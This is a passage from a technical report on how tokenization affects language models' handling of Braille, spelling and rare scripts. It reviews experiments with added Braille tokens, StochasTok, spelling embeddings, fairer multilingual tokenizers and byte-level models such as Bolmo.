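| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 9.46 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B, all four stages | 83.19 | 83.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, stages 2 to 4 | 25.74 | 66.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, stages 3 and 4 | 38.25 | 79.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, stage 4 only | 38.50 | 79.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, all four stages and extra sentences | 91.90 | 61.31 |

The untrained models got almost nothing right, even with the full rules of Chinese Braille and a worked example in the prompt and up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning. But they presumably received the Braille cells as bytes, so their low scores could reflect the lack of special tokens as well as the lack of training.

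All the trained versions have the same 63 added tokens, so the large differences between their scores come from the training. Sentence scores range from 25.74 to 91.90, and extra training on sentences lowered the passage score by 22 points. Each version had only one training run, which may be why leaving out the first stage did more harm than leaving out the first two. No comparison isolates the effect of the added tokens, which would require training Qwen3-8B on the same pairs with its original tokenizer.

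Many of the remaining errors had little to do with how the model received the Braille cells. For example, it wrote the name 李鹏 (Lǐ Péng) as 李捧 (Lǐ Pěng), which has the right sounds but the wrong tone. On a sample of 20 sentences, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the score from 80.90 to 94.59 by correcting the Chinese output without seeing the Braille. This was possible only because the errors were recognisable from context.

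The training also damaged the model's other abilities. Its score on C-Eval, a Chinese test of general knowledge, fell from 77.79 to 29.79 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A version trained with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, kept its C-Eval score but reached only 78.62 on Braille passages.

### Tokens that start with a sound or a meaning

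Instead of leaving the model to learn each new vector from nothing, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BrailleLLM*, started from vectors that the model already had. They used Braille ASCII and made whole groups of cells into tokens. In Chinese, `HV2` stands for the syllable hàn, and 1,152 such groups cover the syllables. If the model's existing tokens for a syllable have the vectors v₁ to vₙ, the vector for the new token starts as their average:

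(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The English experiment used new tokens for 6,000 common words in Braille. Each token starts with a copy of the vector for the printed word, so `L1/` starts with the vector for "least". The model then has to learn how to use these tokens in context, but not what they stand for.

Three datasets of 11,000 examples each cover Chinese news, Chinese school mathematics and English mathematics problems. Software produced the first version of the Braille, and a team of ten specialists corrected it.

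Because checking Chinese Braille is expensive, Huang and colleagues also generated new examples from existing ones. They parsed each sentence into its grammatical parts and swapped some parts for similar ones from other sentences, such as one place name for another. With 3,000 original pairs, these swaps raised the score for turning Chinese into Braille from 79.49 to 87.32. Deleting or inserting material at random instead raised it to 85.71, so most of the gain didn't depend on the grammar.

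Their main experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on the same data in two ways, once with its ordinary tokens and once with the new tokens and starting vectors. The second version is BrailleLLM. These are BLEU scores for turning Braille into print:

| Braille and tokens | 3,000 pairs | 6,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, ordinary tokens | 63.19 | 77.95 | 85.52 |
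| Chinese, new tokens | 82.15 | 88.37 | 91.15 |
| English, ordinary tokens | 76.92 | 85.85 | 88.57 |
| English, new tokens | 81.85 | 87.52 | 89.64 |

A model with ordinary subword tokens can evidently learn to read Braille ASCII from a modest number of examples. The new tokens made learning faster. In Chinese, BrailleLLM did better with 3,000 pairs than the ordinary version did with 6,000, but its advantage shrank from 19 points to under 6 as the data grew.

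In English, the advantage was never more than 5 points, even though the test Braille contained deliberate writing errors such as missing dots. One likely reason is that English Braille ASCII looks a lot like English. In Chinese, that resemblance is misleading, and the ordinary version once turned the Braille for 年幼 (niányòu, "young") into the English word "Nine".

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the token boundaries, because the new tokens' starting vectors also gave the model information about pronunciation that the ordinary version lacked. Testing a third version, with the same new tokens but random starting vectors, would separate the two effects.

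Despite its better tokens, BrailleLLM did poorly on text unlike its training data. Huang and colleagues had trained it only on single sentences with every tone marked, and it scored 5.36 when *Vision-Braille* tested it on long passages with few tones marked.

### A small model for Korean

General models translated Abdullah's Korean Braille data poorly. After training on that data, T5-small made large and stable gains over them on all seven measures of translation quality. A model with 60 million parameters can therefore translate Braille better than much larger ones if it has been trained on the task.

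T5's original tokenizer can't distinguish Unicode Braille cells, so the Braille must have reached the model in some other form, such as Braille ASCII or added tokens. The result is therefore weaker evidence about tokens, because the gain may come partly from a change in the input.

### Reading Braille from photographs

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, divide a photograph into small patches and convert these into vectors without using the text tokenizer. The way a tokenizer splits Braille characters therefore can't cause mistakes when a model reads a photograph of Braille, but the model has to make out the dots.

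*Learning to Read Braille* tested this with 259 photographs of paper, signs and labels. (Its benchmark is also called BrailleBench but has no connection with the text benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.) The 215 photographs of Grade 1 Braille mostly show a word or two, while the 44 of Grade 2 have texts about six times as long on average. The table gives the share of texts that each system transcribed without a single error:

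| System | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.0% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with tools (Codex) | 62.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with tools (Claude Code) | 88.4% | 40.9% |
| Angelina, a dedicated Braille reader | 3.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on Braille images | 87.0% | 61.4% |
| Chandra-OCR-2, trained on Braille images | 85.1% | 54.5% |

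Most general models failed even though they were given the Braille as images, which no tokenizer had split. Part of the difficulty was seeing the dots. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Grade 1 Braille rose from 11 to 63 per cent when it could crop, enlarge and process the image with Codex, OpenAI's tool for programming agents. Opus 5.5 could do the same with Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. It used the tools only to get clearer views and read the dots itself, making up to 62 tool calls for one image.

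Tools helped much less with contractions, which depend on context. The trained Qwen model read 27 of the 44 Grade 2 texts perfectly and Claude Code read 18, though nine more of Claude Code's answers had only spacing errors. Each photograph changes a score by more than two percentage points. Longer texts also leave more room for mistakes, so the drop from Grade 1 to Grade 2 doesn't measure only the difficulty of contractions.

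The trained model has two billion parameters and needs one pass per photograph, while Claude Code took about three minutes and cost $0.58. The untrained models also made errors that someone who can't read Braille couldn't notice. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave "hello world" as the text of eight unrelated photographs.

### Why earlier training images failed

Labelled photographs of Braille are scarce, so researchers train models on computer-generated images. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) turned 100,000 English sentences into pictures of Braille and added flaws like those in photographs taken by blind people. Training on these pictures raised an 11-billion-parameter Llama model from 8.5 to 86.4 on chrF++, a measure of overlap with the correct text that runs from 0 to 100. Most of the improvement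 came from the first 30,000 examples.

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested the model only on other generated pictures. They also asked it questions about paragraphs in Braille, and it got about 50 per cent exactly right. This is weak evidence that the model can read Braille, because they appear to have used a version of the SQuAD dataset in which about half the test questions have no answer, so a model that always declined to answer would score about the same.

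*Learning to Read Braille* trained two models on the same generated pictures and tested them on real photographs. Qwen3.5-2B read 96 per cent of the generated pictures held back for testing, but only 3.3 per cent of the Grade 1 photographs and none of the Grade 2 photographs. The Llama model read 55 per cent of the held-back pictures and 0.5 per cent of the Grade 1 photographs.

The problem was the training images. After training on the earlier set, the Llama model had read one photograph. When the researchers trained the same model by the same method on a new set of 276,717 generated images, it read between 72 and 76 per cent of all 259 photographs, depending on a LoRA setting.

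The new set differs from the old one in several ways:

- Its dots look embossed, with simulated lighting, paper texture, blur and tilt.
- Measurements from real photographs determined most of the dot sizes, spacing and margins.
- The images range from 28 to 2,301 pixels in width, while the earlier ones were all between 488 and 715.
- About a quarter of the texts have scrambled letters, so the model has to read each cell and can't guess the word.
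- About half of the texts are in Grade 2 Braille.

The researchers changed all of this at once, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. A model trained on the earlier set could have relied on that set's uniform layout or on familiar English, and neither would help much with a two-word sign at an angle.

Text length had some effect but was not the main cause. The earlier texts averaged 83 characters and those in the photographs averaged 22, but Qwen3.5-2B still read 73 per cent of the photographs after training on a third set of images, whose texts averaged 148 characters. The model trained on shorter texts read 83 per cent, and the model trained on long texts reached 82 per cent after training on a further 15,000 short examples.

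The researchers looked at the benchmark photographs when choosing which distortions to simulate, and this may have raised the scores a little. But the trained Qwen model also read 94 per cent of 142 images from a separate children's book.

### Data against tokenization

In these experiments, the training data had a larger measured effect than new tokens and informed starting vectors. When only the training images changed, the Llama model went from getting one photograph right to getting about three quarters of them right. On Chinese Braille text, Qwen2.5 gained 22 points from 7,000 extra pairs with its ordinary tokens. New tokens and informed starting vectors together added at most 19 points, and less as the data grew.

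Tokenization still matters when data is scarce, as it usually is for Braille. The Chinese results also come from Braille ASCII, so they don't show how quickly a model could learn Unicode Braille split into bytes. To test the effect of tokenization, researchers could train Qwen3.5-2B on the texts behind the 276,717 images, written in Unicode Braille, once with its ordinary tokenizer and once with a token for each cell. They could then compare the two versions on the same Grade 2 texts.

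## Experiments that keep subword tokens and change the training

Training on Braille text fills one gap in a language model's knowledge. Researchers have also looked for more general fixes that would keep subword tokenization but teach models the letters inside all their tokens or give rare scripts better tokens.

### When models learn letters

Subword models learn spelling from ordinary text, but slowly. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the text. People almost never write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them, so the words around a token reveal little about its spelling.

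To find out how long the learning takes, they trained small models on artificial sentences of 16 "words". Each word was a random string of four, six or eight Latin letters with its own token. The models practised seven tasks on whole words, such as reversing their order, and twelve that involved letters, such as deleting every r. A word that had lost a letter no longer had its own token, so it appeared as single letters. The models could therefore work out which letters each token contained by comparing questions with answers.

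Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later with longer tokens and larger vocabularies. For a given token length, the delay grew with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should make the delay about 1.4 times as long. The table gives the number of training steps before models with four-letter tokens began to succeed at the letter tasks. Training stopped at 750,000 steps.

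| Model | 8,192 words | 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | over 750,000 | over 750,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 |
| 10 million, with letter module | 77,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million, with letter module | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million, with letter module | 20,000 | 45,000 |

The letter module is a small network that reads the letters of every token and passes that information to the main model, which still reads and writes tokens. The module has one million parameters, and with it the smallest model learned letters about as early as an ordinary model fifteen times its size. The tasks and the training text were the same, so hiding the letters inside tokens must account for much of the delay in ordinary models. On Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, the small model without the module never learned the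 letter tasks.

These models were trained only on editing tasks. In full-sized models, other differences can matter more than vocabulary size. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times the size of Amber's, but Llama 3 spelled much better in Hiraoka and Inui's tests, probably because it had far more training.

### Splitting tokens at random

If models learn spelling by seeing the same word split in different ways, as Kaushal and Mahowald proposed, then splitting words in more ways during training should help. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) had already introduced a way to do this for machine translation. During training, the tokenizer randomly skips some of the joins it would normally make, usually with a probability of 10 per cent at each step. The word "newest" is a single token in the toy vocabulary from the start of the report, but if the tokenizer skips the last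 join, the word stays in two pieces, new + est·. After training, the tokenizer makes every join.

BPE-dropout improved translation between English and six other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, by up to 2.3 BLEU points. The benefit shrank as the training data grew. The method also made the training text about 25 per cent longer. Provilkov and colleagues did not test spelling.

Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, proposed a simpler method that works on text after it has been through the tokenizer:

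1. For every token in the vocabulary, list all the ways to cut it into two strings that are also tokens.
2. Tokenize the training text as usual.
3. Pick a position in the text at random and replace the token there with one of its listed pairs. If it has none, leave it alone.
4. Repeat step 3 until the number of picks equals a set share of the original token count, normally 10 per cent.

In the toy vocabulary, "newest" has only one pair on its list, because "ewest" and "west" are not tokens. But the pieces have lists of their own, so later picks can split them further:

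| Picks that hit the word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | newest· |
| 1 | new + est· |
| 2 | ne + w + est· |
| 3 | ne + w + est + · |

Most words in a text stay whole, but over a long training run a common token appears in many different splits. Each pick adds at most one token, so the text grows by no more than 10 per cent. The method also needs no tokens outside the original vocabulary, which makes it easy to use on a finished model. (Cutting tokens in two, one step at a time, can't produce every possible split. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes a variant that samples all of them evenly.)

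### Spelling and arithmetic with StochasTok

Sims and colleagues trained three versions of a 50-million-parameter model on English web text, one with ordinary tokens, one with BPE-dropout and one with StochasTok. They then trained each version on 10,000 multiple-choice questions about spelling. One question is which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's. Others are about which word contains, starts with or ends with certain letters, or which is the longest or shortest.

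The StochasTok model quickly learned to answer nearly all new questions of these kinds correctly. The ordinary model never reached high accuracy, and the BPE-dropout model scored in between. The StochasTok model also did well on questions about substrings that were longer or shorter, relative to the word, than those in its training questions. Results were similar on multiple-choice versions of CUTE's letter tasks and with a different model of 275 million parameters.

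All the models received ordinary, unsplit tokens during the spelling training and the tests, so the StochasTok model had no more information about the letters in "continent" in its input than the others did. It must have learned the letters of its tokens earlier, from the random splits. Merged tokens in a question evidently don't prevent a model from answering correctly if it has learned their letters during training.

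The addition results are similar. GPT-4o's tokenizer turns 2, 20, 200 and 201 into the unrelated labels 17, 455, 1179 and 667, so a model has to learn separately how each number behaves. Sims and colleagues trained models to add numbers up to 1,000 and write the digits of the answer in reverse. With ordinary tokens or BPE-dropout, accuracy rose slowly, as if the models were memorising sums. A model trained on single characters became nearly perfect only when the question was also split into single characters, while the StochasTok model did so however the question was split.

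The StochasTok model was also less sensitive to how ordinary text was split. Sims and colleagues divided "The chef sighed and put the" into tokens in six ways and had both models continue each version. The StochasTok model wrote "dish on the table" five times out of six, while the ordinary model gave a different continuation each time.

An already trained model can also learn this skill. Sims and colleagues trained the 50-million-parameter model for 30,000 ordinary steps, then for 2,000 more with StochasTok, and it could then learn to answer the spelling questions almost perfectly. Another 2,000 ordinary steps did not have this effect. The original GPT-2 also improved substantially after 7,000 steps with StochasTok. In the models trained from scratch, StochasTok did not lower scores on standard tests of language and common sense.

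These models are small by current standards, and they needed thousands of practice questions before their answers reflected what they had already learned. Choosing among a few options is also easier than writing out an edited word. Sims and colleagues tested only English and leave other alphabets to future work.

### Adding letters to each token's vector

Another approach is to build the spelling into the embedding table. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, each token keeps its ordinary vector, and the model also learns 256 new vectors, one for each possible byte. For a token whose first 16 bytes have the vectors b₁ to b₁₆, the calculation is

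letter part = (R₁b₁ + R₂b₂ + … + R₁₆b₁₆) / α

final vector = (ordinary vector + letter part) / 2

R₁ to R₁₆ are rotations that depend on a byte's position in the token, so "on" and "no" get different results. The constant α keeps the letter part about as large as the ordinary vector. Tokens shorter than sixteen bytes get padding, and longer ones are cut off after the sixteenth. In the largest model tested, the byte vectors account for about 393,000 of 918 million parameters.

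The researchers trained pairs of models, nominally from 44 to 816 million parameters, on the same text in the same order. Only one model in each pair had the letter part. The models with it predicted text as well as ordinary models that had used about 8 per cent more computation. This advantage did not shrink in larger models, or when a 106-million-parameter model had ten times as much training data.

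| Test of the largest model | Ordinary | With letter part |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write a word backwards | 0% | 0% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| ARC, easy set (school science) | 51.7% | 53.9% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 42.0% | 42.5% |

The spelling scores rose but stayed low. If the counting test asked only about letters that occur in the word, a model could probably have beaten 27.4 per cent by always answering "one". When asked to write a word backwards, both models wrote it forwards. Scores improved on 16 of 19 standard benchmarks and fell slightly on the other three, though on several of the 19 both models scored close to zero or to the level of guessing.

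Whether the spelling itself caused the general improvement is doubtful. The researchers removed or changed parts of the method and measured the test loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better:

| Version | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 2.912 |
| Full method | 2.897 |
| Without byte positions | 2.899 |
| Each token gets the spelling of a random other token | 2.901 |
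| First character only | 2.907 |
| One extra vector shared by all tokens | 2.912 |
| Letter part alone, no ordinary vector | 2.915 |

Wrong spellings gave nearly three quarters of the benefit of correct ones. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than correct spelling, perhaps from tokens sharing byte vectors, which lets rare tokens benefit from training on common ones. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Itzhak and Levy's, in which spelling information brought no lasting benefit. The researchers did not test the scrambled version on the spelling tasks, where correct letters should matter much more.

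The models' training reveals little about how the method would work outside English. Scores rose on a Chinese test (from 23.0 to 25.7 per cent) and a Korean one (from 13.1 to 29.8 per cent), but guessing would score about 25 per cent on either. The 16-byte limit would also affect scripts unequally, because it covers 16 English letters but only five complete Hindi characters.

### Tokenizers for many scripts

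Designers of fairer tokenizers mostly want to reduce fragmentation, and their tests cover far more languages. Some change the units BPE starts from. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (UBE) keeps UTF-8 for characters of one or two bytes and switches to another standard encoding, UTF-16, for the rest, so a character that took three bytes takes two. It uses a separate set of symbols for each encoding so that the decoder can tell them apart. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens built from 101 languages, UBE needed fewer tokens than ordinary byte-level BPE in 189 of 204 languages, and the largest savings were in scripts such as Ol Chiki, Tifinagh and Tibetan. Language models trained with it were about as good as those trained with ordinary BPE.

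Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, replace UTF-8 with initial tokens based on each character's Unicode script and category. They also block joins that would leave part of a character inside a larger token, as happened with the *Rigveda* in GPT-4's tokenizer. The resulting vocabularies compress text about as well as ordinary ones.

At each step, parity-aware BPE instead joins the pair that most reduces the token count of whichever language currently needs the most tokens. In *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary BPE and with MYTE, which gives short byte codes to meaningful parts of words. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method, on the same text in English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia.

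| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens relative to English, average | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 40.6% | 40.4% | 42.5% |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 61.0% | 58.7% | 54.9% |
| XStoryCloze (choose a story's ending) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 50.6% |
| Translation from English, BLEU | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| Tokens in the training text | 72 billion | 82 billion | 269 billion |

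Parity-aware BPE removed most of the inequality in token counts, but the model did no better on any of these tasks. MYTE improved results on translation and XNLI but worsened them on the other two tasks, and it made the training text almost four times as long. Fairer token counts make a model cheaper to use in Burmese or Khmer, but they don't by themselves make it more capable. About 90 per cent of the training sentences were in English whichever tokenizer was used.

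Altıntaş and Raffel (2026), in *MoTo*, report better results from giving each language its own tokenizer. They built 21 vocabularies of 8,000 tokens each and combined them into one list, which has only 119,716 entries because many tokens occur in several languages. A language label determines which tokenizer splits a document. In models with about a billion parameters, scores improved in 18 of the 21 languages compared with Llama 3's tokenizer, most clearly in non-Latin scripts and in languages such as Turkish and Vietnamese, while English scores stayed about the same. Single tokenizers built on the same mixture of languages also beat Llama 3's in most languages, so part of the gain came from matching the vocabulary to the training text. Altıntaş and Raffel trained each model only once.

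None of these comparisons included spelling or character editing. A tokenizer that encodes Santali in fewer tokens generally does so by merging more, which may also make the letters harder for a model to edit.

### Scripts with little left to split

StochasTok would do almost nothing for Unicode Braille that is already tokenized as single bytes, because a byte token cannot be split further. Spelling bee embeddings would add a vector for the byte 89 to the vector of a token that already represents only that byte. Both methods reveal the contents of merged tokens, but the difficulty here is combining three tokens into a Braille cell and learning what the cell means.

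These training methods could still help with the print side of Braille translation. To write "cat" in Grade 1 Braille, a model has to identify the letters c, a and t in the token. The methods could help in the same way with Braille ASCII, where "cat" is probably one token too.

Byte vectors would again add little to a model with a token for each cell, as in *Vision-Braille*, because the last byte is different for every six-dot cell. A vector for each of the six dots would be more useful, but none of these studies tried this. With dot vectors, the letters c and m would share the vectors for dots 1 and 4 and differ only in dot 3, so the model would get the regularity of the Braille alphabet directly.

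When a tokenizer splits Braille into single bytes, UBE would make the sequence a third shorter. In its version of UTF-16, the letter c (U+2809) becomes the bytes 09 28, and "cat" becomes 09 28 01 28 1E 28, which is six symbols instead of the nine in UTF-8. The first byte of each pair encodes all the dots, and the second is always 28. UBE needs no Braille in its training text to achieve this saving, while ordinary BPE could match it only if its training text contained enough Braille.

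Parity-aware BPE could go further if its designers treated Braille as another language. Its basic form needs the same sentences in every language. These are scarce for Lao, but a program such as liblouis can easily produce them for Braille. To encode Braille in about as many tokens as English, however, parity-aware BPE would have to join cells into whole words, and merged tokens would then replace the individual cells, just as they replace letters in English.

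## Experiments with byte-level models

A byte-level model reads and writes text one byte at a time instead of using merged tokens. Its vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes, sometimes with a few special symbols, so "cat" is the sequence 63 61 74 both as a word and at the start of "catalogue".

Byte-level models can test the prediction that removing merged tokens helps a lot with English spelling but little or not at all in a script that subword tokenizers already fragment fully.

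### The cost of longer input

English text has four or five times as many bytes as tokens. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) trained a byte-level model on mostly English text that averaged 4.4 bytes per token.

The feed-forward part of each layer transforms the vector at each position separately, so the extra length means it does 4.4 times as much work. Attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so it makes 19 times as many comparisons, about 9.7 million instead of about 500,000. When the model generates text, it also has to run once for every byte instead of once for every token.

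Byte-level models do save some computation at each step, because they calculate probabilities for 256 bytes, compared with 128,256 tokens for Llama 3. They also need only a tiny embedding table.

Byte-level input is longest for scripts that use three bytes per character, such as the one used for Hindi. Newer tokenizers shorten the input for these scripts by merging characters, and a plain byte-level model would lose that benefit.

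In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2022) trained a model directly on bytes, despite the longer sequences this produces. The model can process any language without a specially built vocabulary and handles noisy text better than subword models, which may help explain its low error rates on informally spelled Nepali.

Later work tried to reduce the computation that the plain design requires. *EvaByte*, from the University of Hong Kong research group HKUNLP, describes a 6.5-billion-parameter model with a more efficient form of attention, trained on 1.5 trillion bytes. The group reports that the model rivals open subword models trained on five times as much data and generates text up to twice as fast.

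### Grouping the bytes

Many recent byte-level models are hierarchical, which means that they do most of their computation on groups of bytes:

1. One or more small layers process every byte.
2. The model divides the bytes into groups, often about a word long, and produces one vector for each group.
3. A large stack of layers processes only the group vectors.
4. The model passes the results back to the individual bytes, and a few final layers predict the next byte.

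For example, "the newest hat" has 14 bytes but only three words. If each word is a group and the large stack has 20 layers, its layers process 60 vectors in total (3 × 20) instead of 280 (14 × 20).

The grouping that makes this saving possible may also hurt spelling, because it can bring back the problem of merging inside the model. The large stack receives one vector for "newest", much as a subword model does, and the separate letters are available only in the layers before and after it.

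Byte-level models that group bytes may use groups of a fixed size, divide the text at spaces, or imitate a subword tokenizer. In *From Bytes to Ideas*, Videau describes a multi-level model that combines bytes into words, then words into pairs, and then into groups of up to four words. The deeper levels have to predict further ahead, so they deal more with meaning and less with spelling.

The Byte Latent Transformer, one of the first large hierarchical models, starts a new group of bytes where the next byte is hard to predict, as the first letter of a word often is. Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that it averaged 54.1 per cent on CUTE, the benchmark of letter and word editing. Olmo 3, an open subword model of similar size, scored 56.9 per cent.

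### Converting a subword model

The developers of subword models keep improving their training methods and data, and few groups have the resources to match this for a byte-level model built from scratch. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore converted the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 into a byte-level model called Bolmo. The conversion took less than 1 per cent of the training such a model normally needs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also developed Olmo, announced Bolmo in *Introducing Bolmo* (2025). *Nature* published the method in 2026, according to LMU Munich's news release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

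Bolmo keeps Olmo's large stack of layers and adds small byte-level parts before and after it. The first part gives each byte a vector for its own value, plus the vector of the longest Olmo token that ends at that byte. With the toy vocabulary built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", and leaving out the end marker, these would be the tokens for "newest":

| Byte | n | e | w | e | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
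| Longest token ending there | n | ne | new | e | es | est |

Bolmo still uses Olmo's subword vectors, but every letter also has its own vector. Minixhofer and colleagues report that making the first part of the model larger would generally work as well without the subword vectors, but would require more computation.

A small network then marks where each group ends. It learns to put the boundaries where Olmo's tokenizer would, and in a prompt it can also use the next byte. The extra byte helps because a tokenizer may keep "flowers" whole but split "flowerbed" after "flower", and the bytes of "flower" alone don't show which word is coming.

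The conversion has two stages. In the first, which uses 9.8 billion tokens of text, the large stack stays fixed while the new parts learn to imitate Olmo. One of the goals is to give each piece of text the same probability as Olmo does. Olmo assigns a single probability to the token "cat", while Bolmo arrives at one by multiplication:

P(cat) = P(c) × P(a, after c) × P(t and end of group, after ca)

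The calculation has to include the end of the group because "cat" could also be the start of "cattle". Bolmo's output has two versions of every byte, one that ends a group and one that doesn't, so there are 512 options at each step.

In the second stage, the whole model trains on 39.3 billion tokens, and the large stack can learn to use the new information about letters. Most of these tokens are ordinary training text, but about 0.04 per cent are letter exercises, such as spelling a word, reversing it, or deleting and swapping its letters. The exercises use 150,000 English words, none of which occur in the CUTE test.

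### What the bytes added

Bolmo did much better than Olmo 3 at editing letters. Minixhofer and colleagues also trained the original Olmo 3 for another 39.3 billion tokens on the same mixture of text as Bolmo, including the letter exercises, so we can estimate how much of the gain came from using bytes.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, further trained | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
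| EXECUTE (CUTE's tasks in other languages) | 55.1% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics | 55.3% | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 66.3% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Programming | 39.5% | 37.8% | 40.7% |

On CUTE, further training raised the score by 16.0 points while the model kept its subword tokens, and switching to bytes added another 5.7. About three quarters of Bolmo's gain on CUTE therefore came from the further training. On EXECUTE, further training added 14.1 points and switching to bytes added only 2.4.

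The letter exercises probably account for most of the improvement from further training, because scores in the other three rows fell. The exercises were a tiny share of the text but very similar to the test tasks. All of them were in English, so the gains on EXECUTE suggest that the models learned something about editing that carries over to other languages.

The comparison slightly favours Bolmo. It had already trained on 9.8 billion tokens of the same mixture in the first stage, so its training included about a quarter more letter exercises than that of the further-trained Olmo. It also has about 330 million more parameters.

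However, Bolmo may have needed the exercises just as much. Minixhofer and colleagues observed that byte-level models did not learn to manipulate letters in such a short training run without the exercises. Longer training, more varied text or larger byte-level parts might have had the same effect.

Bytes helped less on EXECUTE than on CUTE. This may be because they help less in scripts whose characters the tokenizer already separates, but an average over several languages is weak evidence for that. The English exercises may also have prepared Bolmo better for CUTE than for EXECUTE.

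Bolmo's lower score in mathematics is mostly not due to bytes either, since Olmo's score fell nearly as much after further training. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that both models lost some of what they had learned because the new training text was less varied.

Bolmo is somewhat slower than Olmo when its byte groups are as long as Olmo's tokens. It generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with Olmo's 150, and processes a 72,000-byte prompt in about 1 second, compared with Olmo's 0.8 seconds. Training Bolmo to form longer groups makes it faster but gradually reduces quality, and it overtakes Olmo at about 6.6 bytes per group. Longer tokens also speed up a subword model, but only up to a point, because they require a larger vocabulary, and calculating a probability for every token then takes a growing share of the time.

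### Byte-level models without letter exercises

Minixhofer and colleagues also tested three byte-level models that other developers had trained from scratch. All three did worse than the original Olmo 3.

| Model | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|
| EvaByte | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| TFree-Hat | 54.2% | 41.6% |
| Byte Latent Transformer | 52.3% | 46.3% |
| Olmo 3 (subword) | 56.9% | 55.1% |

Byte-level input is not enough by itself to make a model good at spelling. But the comparison doesn't rule out that bytes help, because Olmo 3 probably had far more training than the other models. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that both subword and byte-level models learn about letters as training continues, and that byte-level models learn sooner.

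Results for smaller models are just as mixed. Two hierarchical byte-level models, H-Nets, scored 17.4 and 24.2 per cent on CUTE, below the 27.5 per cent of OLMo 2, a subword model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller Byte Latent Transformer scored 37.6 per cent. Applying Bolmo's method to OLMo 2 raised its score to 60.0 per cent, but the contribution of bytes is unknown without a further-trained OLMo 2 for comparison.

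### Pure and hierarchical models with the same training

Bolmo may have gained little from bytes because most of its layers process groups of bytes. To study this, Edman and Fraser trained models from scratch, varying how many layers work on individual bytes and where those layers are. Their hierarchical models group bytes into words by splitting the text at spaces.

The smaller models have 12 layers and about 100 million parameters and were trained on 1 billion words of English text. The larger ones have 24 layers and about 400 million parameters and were trained on 4 billion words. At each size, Edman and Fraser also trained a subword model with OLMo 2's vocabulary.

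Every model was then trained on 500 examples for each of CUTE's tasks except the two on similarity. In one version, the models trained only on these examples, which shows how well each design can learn the tasks. In the other, the examples made up 1 per cent of the training data and the rest was ordinary text, so the models had to learn to edit letters while continuing to learn general English.

These are the CUTE scores for the main 24-layer designs. Speed and memory are relative to the pure byte-level model, so a speed of 2 means twice as fast.

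| Design | Exercises only | Exercises in ordinary text | Training speed | Speed in use | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 layers on bytes | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 on words, near the end | 91.7% | 51.2% | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 12 on words, alternating | 95.9% | 43.1% | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 12 on words, in the middle | 94.3% | 40.7% | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 12 on words, near the start | 96.3% | 30.5% | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
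| 18 on words, alternating | 91.8% | 44.3% | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| 18 on words, in the middle | 91.6% | 26.4% | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| 18 on words, near the start | 92.0% | 17.8% | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| Subword | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.21 | 3.62 | 0.52 |

With only the letter exercises, the pure byte-level model learned the tasks almost perfectly, while the subword model got fewer than half the answers right. Both models were trained on the same text and the same examples, so this is strong evidence that merging makes letters harder to learn, at least for a small model with little training on these tasks.

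The comparison holds the amount of text constant but not the amount of computation. The subword model trained about three times as fast, so it could have been trained on about three times as much text in the same time. Edman and Fraser did not test how much of the gap the extra text would close.

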